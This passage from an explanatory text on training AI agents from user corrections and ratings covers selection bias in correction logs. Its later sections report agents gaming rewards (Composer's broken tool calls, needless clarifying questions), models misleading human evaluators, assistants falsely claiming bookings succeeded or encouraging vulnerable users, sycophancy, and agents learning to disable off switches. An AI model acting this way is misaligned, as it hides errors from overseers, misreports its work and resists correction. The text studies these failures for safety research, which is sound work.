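A complaint often describes a better answer. Liu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had led to complaints, with and without seeing the complaint, and fine-tuned the two small models on the results. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen requests. MT-Bench consists of 80 short questions written for the purpose, and WildBench of longer and harder requests from real users. These are the results for training on WildChat:

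| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, new answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, new answers | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Much of the improvement came from copying a stronger model, since even random requests helped. Using the complaints gave the best results of the three on the short questions and the worst on the hard ones. This is probably because, as Liu and colleagues also suggest, complaints add wishes that weren't in the request. Suppose a user asks for a chart of sales and then says they wanted it in dollars. A model that learns to answer the first message with a chart in dollars is learning to guess. Guessing can help when a request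 is vague, but it does harm when the request already says exactly what the user wants.

Jin and colleagues had more success with preference pairs. They had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite its own answers using the user's complaint, then trained it with DPO to prefer the rewrites to the originals. A language model judged the trained model's answers better than ChatGPT's original answers in 52.0% of comparisons, up from 32.5% before training. But a model trained on rewrites produced without the complaint won 46.3%, so most of the gain didn't depend on what users had said.

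The gain depended heavily on filtering, shrinking from 23.4 points to 2.5 without it. The researchers discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Real conversations contain bad advice and contradictory requests, so they needed something besides users' reactions to select the useful examples. To the extent that the filtering relies on a model trained on annotators' judgments, those judgments still influence what the assistant learns from its users.

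Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a reward model and without rewrites. They show the model the user's next message $o$ and calculate how this changes the probability of each token $y_i$ in the answer it had already given:

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}.$$

Training makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet" and objects that they had asked for only one word. Suppose that seeing the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.5 to 0.05. $A_i$ is then 0.4 for "YES" and −2.3 for the comma, so training reinforces the answer and discourages the explanation. If the user had moved on to another topic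 instead, the probabilities would hardly have changed, so training would hardly have changed the model.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 14,000 conversations selected because they contained feedback. All five benchmark scores improved, but only by 0.8 to 2.6 points. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller, and the score for difficult maths and coding questions fell by 0.6 points. The method also depends on the model interpreting the objection correctly. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on one benchmark but lost 1.2 on the maths and coding questions.

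### Learning one preference for everyone

All these methods can pool the reactions of many users, who want different things. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. By this estimate, 49.9% preferred long and informative answers, 36.0% preferred concise ones and the rest showed no clear preference.

Suppose the users with a preference all supply the same number of preference pairs and always choose the length they like. Long answers then win 58% of the comparisons. If the reference policy writes long and short answers equally often, DPO with $\beta=1$ produces a model that gives everyone a long answer 58% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, a more typical setting, the odds are raised to the tenth power, and the share becomes 96%. More data would make these percentages more precise but wouldn't help the users who want short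 answers. In practice, users don't contribute equally, so the pooled model also favours those who give the most feedback.

Pooling data across users still has advantages, because most users want working code and correct facts, and a shared model learns this from all of them at once. Jin and colleagues found that training on conversations with 1,268 users gave better results than training on the same amount of data from ten users.

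They also kept the same weights for all users but gave the model a written summary of each user's preferences, so that it could treat them differently. To test the summary's value in training, they compared a reward model that saw it with one that didn't. Both produced about the same score on a general benchmark, but the summary raised the share of personalisation comparisons won from 52.7% to 61.0%. This method doesn't help users with no history, and a wrong summary leads to wrong answers.

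### Organisations and individuals

Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. This makes sense where colleagues share conventions, for example if a company requires a test for every new function, but a single organisation produces less data. At the rates assumed above, comparing two versions took about 310,000 requests. A company with 200 programmers who each make 20 requests a day would need eleven weeks to produce that many, so it couldn't update its model every five hours using only its own programmers' reactions. The model would also still be fitted to the average programmer in the company, so a new employee who needs explanations would get an assistant trained mostly on the reactions of colleagues who don't need them.

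A single person provides even less data, but their reactions should be more consistent. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who liked concise, casual answers. After 50 interactions, the trained model's answers beat the original model's in over 85% of comparisons. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. This is useful if a person changes their mind, but if two people with opposite tastes took turns with the same model, each would presumably undo what it had learned from the other.

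*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one that studied correction timing) compared training one shared model with training a separate model for each user. A simulated student, teaching assistant and teacher used an agent for homework, grading and comments. The researchers counted the sessions until the agent met a user's preferences without a reminder. The shared model took 10.3 sessions on average, and the separate models took 15.0. Two systems that stored memories instead of updating weights took about 15, whether shared or separate.

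The result favours pooling, but the conditions were easy. The three users never asked for the same kind of work, so the task was enough to identify which preference applied. Their preferences were also simple, such as a grading report of at least 100 tokens. Two teachers who disagree about how to comment on the same homework would be a harder test.

If each user has a separate memory, one person's mistakes or bad intentions mostly affect that person. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour, and in a shared model such an attempt could change the answers other people get. But a stored memory makes every prompt longer and, like CIPHER's descriptions, can keep repeating an error. A separate set of weights for each user avoids the longer prompts but requires far more testing. Cursor tests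 one shared version of Composer before each release, whereas a company that trained a separate model for every customer would have to test every model after each update.

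## Selection bias in correction records

Training on users' reactions works best when the errors people correct resemble the errors the agent makes. Often they don't, because people correct some kinds of error far more often than others. With this selection bias, the number of logged corrections can fall while the agent is getting worse.

### How an error reaches the log

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to speed up a program. The agent does so but also removes a check that kept the program from overwriting customer records. Several things have to happen before this mistake appears in the log as a correction.

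A programmer has to notice a mistake before correcting it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that permission prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py" permits whatever that script does. In 80 of the 290 incident reports the paper examines, actions ran without a prompt because users had switched prompts off. Few people check afterwards either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% reported logging or auditing what the agent did.

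The programmer then has to recognise the change as a mistake. In the same survey, 51% said it was hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible, and code with a missing check can look normal.

Operators also have to care enough to make the effort of intervening, which MILE's intervention model includes. If the program is a prototype with no real customers, fixing the missing check may not be worth another round with the agent.

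Someone who cares about an error may still be unable to correct it. They may not know how to write the check, or the program may already have overwritten the records. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

Finally, the correction has to take a form that the system logs. The programmer might instead restore the check by hand in another editor, or abandon the session and start a new one. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 37% often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. A logged rejection can also be ambiguous, so *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that permission systems let users distinguish between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach.

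An error's chance of reaching the log is the product of its chances of passing each step, given that it passed the earlier ones. In an invented example, an obvious error has a 98% chance of passing each of the five steps, or about 90% overall. The missing check has chances of 40%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 80%, or about 10% overall.

The log also contains corrections of things that weren't errors. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a language model to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason. In 7% of cases the user already had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed the requirements. An algorithm that penalises every interruption would penalise the agent in all these cases.

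### Fewer corrections, more faults

Suppose an agent makes 100 visible faults and 100 hidden ones. Operators correct 90% of the visible faults and 10% of the hidden ones. The company trains on these corrections and releases an update that makes half as many visible faults and twice as many hidden ones:

| | Visible | Hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults before the update | 100 | 100 | 200 |
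| Corrections before the update | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Faults after the update | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Corrections after the update | 45 | 20 | 65 |

Corrections fall by 35% while faults rise by 25%. The training data make this outcome more likely because 90% of the corrections concern visible faults, so a change that removes some visible faults but adds hidden ones will look like progress.

If the engineer knows the correction probabilities, there is a simple remedy. Inverse-probability weighting counts each correction as $1/p_i$ faults, where $p_i$ is the probability that an operator corrects a fault of that kind:

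$$\hat N=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{p_i}.$$

After the update this gives $45/0.9+20/0.1=50+200=250$, the true number of faults. The method works because a fault with a 10% chance of correction counts as ten if it is corrected and zero if it isn't, so it counts as one on average. Training can use the same weights, in which case a corrected hidden fault would count nine times as much as a corrected visible one. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) credits the estimator to Horvitz and Thompson, who published it in 1952.

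The log alone isn't enough to estimate these probabilities, however. The ten corrections of hidden faults before the update could have come from 100 faults with a 10% chance of correction, 20 with a 50% chance, or 1,000 with a 1% chance. The choice of probability also affects whether the update appears to have improved the agent. If operators correct 20% of hidden faults, the estimate is 150 both before and after the update. A lower rate would mean the update made the agent worse, and a higher rate would mean it made the agent better. As *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* (2019) notes, when the chance of selection depends on the missing label, estimating that chance requires labels for the unselected cases.

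Knowing the probabilities doesn't remove the noise either. If operators correct each fault independently, the estimated rise of 50 faults has a standard error of about 52, so it could easily be due to chance. The fall of 35 corrections is misleading, but it looks statistically convincing because its standard error is only about 6.

Ratings have the same problem. Suppose 80% of an assistant's answers are good, and users rate 1% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 8 get a thumbs-up and 20 get a thumbs-down. An assistant with 29% good answers would produce the same counts if users rated 2.8% of answers regardless of quality.

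Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated such ratings on a public dataset, using another model's scores as a stand-in for true quality. The plain average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models with only vague assumptions about response rates were wrong by 22 to 33 points, while a model with rough prior knowledge of those rates was wrong by 4 to 13. The researchers say a company can get this knowledge from its feedback channel. But the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up depends on quality as well as response rates, so at least some of it has to come from elsewhere, such as a survey of users who gave no rating.

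### Attention in practice

Automation complacency is the tendency to watch an automated system less closely because it usually works. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people monitored automation less closely when busy with other tasks, as programmers who use agents to save time often are. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term approval fatigue for the same problem with permission prompts.

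In a test that Anthropic reported in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and the software replaced one permission prompt per session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If an agent proposed dangerous commands at a constant rate and operators rejected them at these rates, its log would contain about 70% fewer rejections late in a session, and the agent would seem to have become safer.

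The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the quickest to approve from the start. And Anthropic used the study to argue for replacing manual approval with its own automated check. Even so, few people would expect a catch rate as low as 14% for commands that were meant to look dangerous.

Correction records also depend on how the agent asks for approval. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably fine but gave the user a better idea. An engineer who compared the two rates could conclude that the agent plans badly and executes its plans well, when users may just read plans more carefully than permission requests.

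Experience changes the kind of correction people make. According to Anthropic's study of autonomy, newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to new users approving each step, and so rarely needing to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

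This is some evidence that users don't simply stop supervising an agent once they trust it. But only people who kept using the product reached 750 sessions, and they may have supervised differently from the beginning. The shift means that training data from experienced users would contain fewer rejected commands and more interruptions for the same agent. An engineer who counted only interruptions would think the agent performed nearly twice as badly for those users.

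Supervision is also less common on complex tasks. For agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. If agents make more errors on complex tasks, the correction record is least complete for the tasks where it would be most useful.

### Differences between operators

Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. Developers who gave more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often.

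Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its other actions carefully. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. A log from the careful reviewers could therefore include corrections for most of the faulty code but very few for dangerous commands.

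Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might increase both how many problems they hear about and how much they approve.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and people probably overstate their care. Most also said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so a correction log will tend to underrepresent errors in actions that people think of as harmless, such as reading a file.

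Yan's experiment suggests that the number of prompts doesn't fully explain why people fail to block an agent's excessive actions. In the experiment, 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. Another first set rules for four categories, such as spending money or deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet the share of excessive actions it blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, participants had personally approved 133.

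People may have felt protected because they had written the rules. Some may also have liked the extra actions, even though they hadn't asked for them. Either way, the log would contain 133 approvals of behaviour outside the assigned task. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

People can also rely too little on automation and override it when it is right, as participants sometimes did in the pilot by Teegavarapu and colleagues. Inverse-probability weighting can amplify these mistakes. If an operator accidentally corrects a good action and the engineer classifies that action as a hidden fault, a weight of ten makes the single mistake count as ten faults.

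### What changes with each update

An update changes the operator's behaviour along with the agent's. In the worked example, visible faults become half as common, so operators have less reason to keep looking. Suppose their correction rates then fall from 90% to 80% for visible faults and from 10% to 5% for hidden ones. The log then contains 40 corrections of visible faults and 10 of hidden ones. An engineer who applies the old probabilities gets $40/0.9+10/0.1\approx 144$ faults, which is fewer than the original 200, but the true number is 250. Engineers therefore have to re-estimate the probabilities for every version, and there is hardly time to do so when updates come every five hours, as at Cursor.

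The next round of training then uses this poorer record. The problem can grow even if no agent seeks out unobserved errors, although training can also reward doing so.

A company might instead ask operators whether the new version is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested how well people can judge this. 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with lava and marked the moves they would have made differently. The software then chose, from a set of ready-made policies, one that best matched all their corrections so far. Over five rounds, most participants saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep.

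A control group saw no comparison and always got the new policy. That policy was better in 74% of cases on the board where the participant had given the corrections, but in only 65% on average across 18 boards. Agreement with the corrections was therefore a better guide to how well the policy performed in the situation where people had made them than in other situations.

When an update made the agent worse, participants who saw both policies on the board they had just corrected chose the better policy only 42.0% of the time. This was below chance, even though the researchers had told them that updates could do harm. Participants who saw the policies on a board where the policies' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time. However, replaying the corrected situation gave people a stronger sense of how their feedback had changed the agent.

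The better comparison is hard to reproduce outside a game. The researchers used the true scoring rule to find the board where the scores differed most, and an engineer doesn't have that rule for a real user. The engineer could instead look for situations where the two policies act most differently, but some of those differences won't matter to the user.

### Random audits

The most direct remedy is to have an auditor check a random sample of the agent's actions, whether or not the operator corrected them. The operator's attention then has no influence on which actions the auditor sees.

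Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Edit Localization Amplifies Relative Selection Bias*, write that the audit sample has to include every kind of case the engineer wants to draw conclusions about, with a known chance of selection for each, and that the instructions must define what counts as a correction. If the company can match each audited case to the log, it can also estimate how often operators correct each kind of fault. Auditors also have to be able to recognise hidden faults, because the audit will reproduce the bias if they miss the same ones as operators.

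The main drawback of auditing is the labour it requires. Suppose the 200 and 250 faults in the example each occurred in 10,000 actions, so the fault rate rose from 2% to 2.5%. Reliably detecting this rise would require auditing about 14,000 actions per version. At five minutes per action, that is over 1,100 hours of work per version. Smaller audits can still find common faults that operators never correct. They are much less useful for estimating weights, because an audit of 1,000 actions before the update would find about ten hidden faults, of which operators would have corrected about one.

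Planting errors takes less effort. Anthropic's swapped prompt directly measured how often people caught a particular kind of mistake, and the test was harmless because the command never ran. The method assumes that real errors are as noticeable as planted ones. Operators who know about the practice may also look for planted errors, which could make them more careful than usual.

### Modelling attention

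An engineer can also estimate the correction probability from recorded data, such as how many prompts the user has seen or how long they looked at the current one. With the rates from Anthropic's test, a rejection early in a session would get a weight of about 6, and one after 50 prompts would get a weight of 20.

This assumes that among cases with the same recorded circumstances, the corrected ones are typical of the rest. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which that assumption fails. Half the cases call for no change to the model and half call for a change of 2, so the right average is 1. Operators correct 10% of the first kind and 90% of the second, so the average in the log is 1.8. If the recorded circumstances don't distinguish the two kinds, the attention model assigns both a probability of 50%. That is accurate on average, but it gives every correction the same weight, so the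 weighted average is still 1.8. More data or a better-fitted model of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* examined a related problem, in which a measure of how faithful a language model's written reasoning is was calculated only from questions the model had answered correctly. The true value for all questions was 50.7%. Weighting by the estimated chance of a correct answer gave 56.4% with one method and 55.5% with another, removing only 23% and 34% of the selection bias. Human corrections might depend more on things the system records, but an engineer can't know this without an audit.

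No weighting method works for faults that operators never correct, because the log contains no examples to weight. Faults that they rarely correct get large weights, so a few unusual corrections can dominate training. Engineers often cap the weights to prevent this, but capping brings back some of the bias. Recording where and how long users look takes away some of their privacy.

### Silence and weights for operators

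Expert Intervention Learning treats most uncorrected behaviour as good enough. A more cautious engineer can treat it as unlabelled. In the worked example of 10,000 actions, the first log contains 9,900 uncorrected actions, 100 of which are faulty. If the engineer labels all 9,900 as good, training reinforces the 100 faults, 90 of which are hidden.

Silence still carries some information. If 1% of actions contain a visible fault, an action the operator leaves uncorrected has only about a 0.1% chance of containing one. For hidden faults, silence lowers the chance only from 1% to 0.9%. So it would be reasonable to treat an uncorrected action as approved with respect to the kinds of error that operators nearly always catch, and as unlabelled with respect to the rest. This again requires rough knowledge of the correction probabilities. Treating all uncorrected actions as unlabelled avoids this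 requirement, but it leaves few examples of good behaviour in the training data, and a policy trained mostly on what to avoid may become overly conservative.

Weights for individual operators address a different imbalance, which arises when some operators correct faults more often than others. Suppose two programmers each encounter 100 faults, and one corrects 50 of them while the other corrects 5. In the pooled log, 91% of the corrections come from the first programmer. Giving the second programmer's corrections ten times the weight makes the two programmers count equally.

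This weighting is fair if the two programmers differ only in attentiveness. If the second had easier tasks, met only ten faults and corrected half of them, the extra weight would exaggerate the problems of easy work and amplify any mistakes in those five corrections. A single weight per person also can't represent the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who examine code carefully but approve commands without looking. A larger weight is not enough for weak users, who fix only some of what bothers them, because their other preferences may not appear in the log.

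### Outcomes that don't depend on corrections

An engineer can avoid relying on the operator's attention by measuring results, such as whether the program passes its tests or the wheelchair touches a wall. These measurements can also help explain why operators are making fewer corrections. Anthropic's staff intervened 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The fall in interventions alone could have meant that people were paying less attention, but together with the higher success rate it is better evidence that the agent had improved.

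Outcome measures can have selection bias too. To compare manual approval with its automated check, Anthropic had a model grade real sessions for harm, regardless of whether the user had objected. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically checked ones. But Anthropic graded only sessions that its safety software had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. If the software flags more harmless sessions under one system than under the other, the percentages will differ even if the agent does equal harm under both. Users also chose which system to work with, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

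Building a good outcome measure takes effort, and the engineer has to know in advance which results matter. A test suite would catch the missing check on customer records only if someone had written a test for it.

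## How agents learn to avoid correction instead of error

Engineers train an agent on corrections so that it makes fewer errors and therefore needs fewer corrections. But corrections also become rarer if operators stop noticing errors, or if the agent stops attempting work in which it might make them. Correction avoidance is behaviour that lowers the number of corrections without removing the errors that prompted them. Selection bias keeps some errors out of the correction log even if the agent never changes, and training on that log can then change the agent so that more of its errors go unrecorded.

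### Why hiding a fault can pay

Suppose a coding agent has written a program that stops with an error message on some of the user's files. Training gives the agent −1 for each correction and also subtracts something for the time it spends. The user notices the fault 80% of the time and always corrects it when they do. The agent has three options:

| What the agent does | Cost of extra work | Chance of a correction | Total cost |
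|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the fault | 0 | 80% | 0.8 |
| Repairs it | 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 |
| Makes the program skip those files silently | 0.1 | 0% | 0.1 |

Training favours the last option, although it leaves the user worse off than the error message would. The agent's behaviour varies from run to run, and in some runs it writes code that suppresses errors. Those runs receive more reward on average, so training makes such code more likely, even if the agent has no intention to deceive. The agent does have to write such code at least occasionally at first, because training can't reinforce something that never happens.

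A larger penalty for corrections helps if users still have some chance of noticing the fault. Suppose they notice the skipped files 10% of the time and each correction carries a penalty of $\lambda$ instead of 1. Hiding the fault then has an expected loss of $0.1+0.1\lambda$, while repairing it still has a loss of 0.5, so repair becomes the better choice once $\lambda$ is above 4. If nobody ever notices, no penalty is large enough. A larger penalty also makes any risky work less attractive, which gives the agent a reason to do less.

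### Four routes

An agent can avoid corrections in at least four ways:

| Route | Wheelchair | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding work | Stands still in the middle of the corridor | Asks another question instead of changing the code |
| Moving errors to where nobody sees or scores them | Scrapes the wall only on the side the user can't see | Suppresses an error message |
| Influencing the operator | Announces that the path is clear when it isn't | Claims to have tested a change that it hasn't |
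| Preventing the intervention | Ignores the joystick | Disables the stop button |

Some of the actions an agent uses to avoid correction are right in other circumstances. A coding agent should ask a question if the request is ambiguous, and a robotic wheelchair should stand still if its destination is unclear. To tell whether an agent is avoiding correction, an engineer has to check whether unclear requests or likely penalties prompt its questions.

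### Composer's broken tool calls

The clearest product examples come from Cursor, which retrains its coding agent Composer on users' reactions every few hours. To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that the editor carries out. If the format is wrong, nothing happens. Cursor originally discarded examples with broken tool calls from the training data, so a broken call could never receive a negative reward. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer began to emit broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

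Training could produce this behaviour without any plan on the model's part, although they write that it "figured out" the trick and used it deliberately. Suppose that on some kind of hard task Composer makes a real attempt 98% of the time and emits a broken call 2% of the time. Most attempts fail and receive negative rewards, so training makes attempts less likely. Broken calls aren't in the training data, so they are never penalized directly, and they become more likely as attempts become less likely. On easy tasks, most attempts succeed and receive positive rewards, which makes attempts more likely and broken calls less likely. Broken calls therefore become concentrated on the tasks where Composer tends to fail. This explanation assumes that Cursor trains Composer with a policy gradient, as it does Tab.

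Cursor's repair was to keep the broken calls in the data and count them as negative examples.

### Composer's unwritten code

Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes. It couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, and not to edit too eagerly. But because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer edited. The editing rate would have kept falling steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the rate.

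Cursor doesn't explain the quirk, but it could come from a reward that edits can lower but never raise. Suppose a bad edit scores −1, and a good edit or a question scores 0. An edit with a 95% chance of being good then has an expected reward of −0.05, so asking is better even when the agent is almost certainly right. If good edits scored 1, the same edit would have an expected reward of 0.9, and asking would be better only for edits with less than a 50% chance of being good.

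An agent that edits less often can look better on other measures. If it makes only its safest edits, a larger share of them will survive. Cursor reported that Composer 1.5's edits survived more often after this kind of training, but it didn't say whether both versions edited equally often.

Cursor has published a chart of the editing rate, but not the reward formula. It also hasn't reported how often Composer made broken calls, how long either behaviour lasted or how many users it affected. Outsiders know that both behaviours occurred in a product, but can't judge how much harm they did or whether the fixes had side effects.

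Meta's chatbot also did less after training on heart reactions. It said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example from Han and colleagues, a user greets the chatbot and it replies that it was nice chatting. The chatbot learned to attract praise rather than avoid corrections, but an assistant that ends conversations early also gives its users less to correct.

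### Errors that reviewers miss

The scoring system missed Composer's broken calls. People who check the work can also miss errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human evaluators.

For the programming part of the study, the researchers first watched how people check programs. Their evaluators, ten students with programming experience, wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They used about 34 tests per problem to measure whether its programs worked. Training barely made the programs more correct, but evaluators with ten minutes per program approved 14.3 percentage points more of them. The share of programs they judged wrongly rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, contained fewer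 of the mistakes people usually look for, and could pass every test the evaluator wrote.

A second model answered questions about long texts and argued for its answers. Evaluators with three minutes per question accepted 41.0% of its wrong answers before it was trained on a reward that imitated human judgments, and 65.1% afterward. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

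Nobody told these models to mislead anyone, and real people judged their output. However, the programming reward was a deliberately crude imitation of a hurried reviewer, so it isn't surprising that the model learned to satisfy that kind of reviewer. The models were also small by today's standards. An operator who uses a program for weeks has more chances to find its faults than an evaluator with ten minutes, but faults found after weeks will often come too late for the next round of training, which will mostly reflect what people noticed at first.

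### Influencing the operator

In an early and influential experiment on this route, Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, the user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the assistant can see. The simulated user tends to give a bad rating if the assistant mentions the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip (for example, by mentioning bad weather) or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

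In another setting, the assistant acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Some of them rated answers highly when the assistant encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the assistant learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. The users' descriptions hinted at who was gullible, but the assistant also learned to do this without that hint. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

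Adding safety examples to the training data didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, even when they made up 75% of the data. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. With this filter, the booking assistant no longer learned to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

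The users in these experiments were simulated by language models with instructions about what to reward, so the results show only what training does if some people respond that way. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority plausibly does, and that testing this on real users would be costly and ethically difficult.

#### What has happened since

Less than six months later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, conceded that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. This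 is evidence from a real product that training on ratings can move a model towards pleasing people, but OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

Ratings can also favour influence that users may later regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later felt that the words weren't their own.

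The study is observational, so it can't show that training on ratings caused this behaviour, but it does show that training on thumbs-up ratings wouldn't reliably remove it. Neither this study nor the GPT-4o case shows a product learning to single out vulnerable users, which is the most worrying of Williams and colleagues' results.

An assistant can also influence what people ask of it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) argues from theory that a model can score better by inducing users to submit requests it handles well. Suppose people bring an assistant 100 easy requests and 100 hard ones, and correct 5% of the easy answers and 40% of the hard ones. That makes 45 corrections in 200 requests, or 22.5%. If bad experiences lead them to stop bringing 80 of the hard requests, 13 corrections in 120 requests remain, and the correction rate falls to about 11% even though the answers are no better.

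### When a supervisor overrides the action

Whether an agent learns to prevent interventions depends partly on the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents that earn a task reward while a supervisor sometimes replaces their actions. Interventions carry no penalty, but they can reduce the task reward the agent earns. The researchers describe the supervisor by a function $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, the probability that action $a$ is carried out in situation $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without a supervisor, this is the policy's own probability for $a$.

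Like RLIF, many algorithms estimate the value of the executed action from its reward and the value of a next action, but they differ in which next action they use. Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent could disable an off switch that might otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions became random.

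| Algorithm | Next action in the update | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimated value | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The one the policy would choose | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one actually carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | None, since it compares whole policies by their total reward | Yes | No |

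To see why, suppose the wheelchair's user always stops it at the kitchen door. Without discounting, driving through the kitchen would be worth 10, being stopped is worth 0, and a detour without any stop is worth 6. Q-learning values reaching the door by the best action from there, driving through, so it gives the route a value of 10. The chair keeps going to the door, and the user keeps stopping it. Virtual Sarsa also gives the route a value of 10, because its policy would choose to drive through. Empirical Sarsa uses the stop that actually happened, so it gives the route a value of 0 and the chair takes the detour. Evolution strategies would also find the detour, because policies that take it earn more in total.

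Q-learning and virtual Sarsa act as if nobody will override them, so they have no reason to avoid being overridden. This brings them close to safe interruptibility, which means that interruptions do not teach an agent to seek or prevent interruption. But an agent that ignores overrides also ignores damage to itself, which is why both algorithms drink the whisky. The proofs also require the agent to carry out every action now and then in every situation. If the user has never let the chair through the kitchen, Q-learning cannot learn that this route is worth 10.

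#### Passing an inspection

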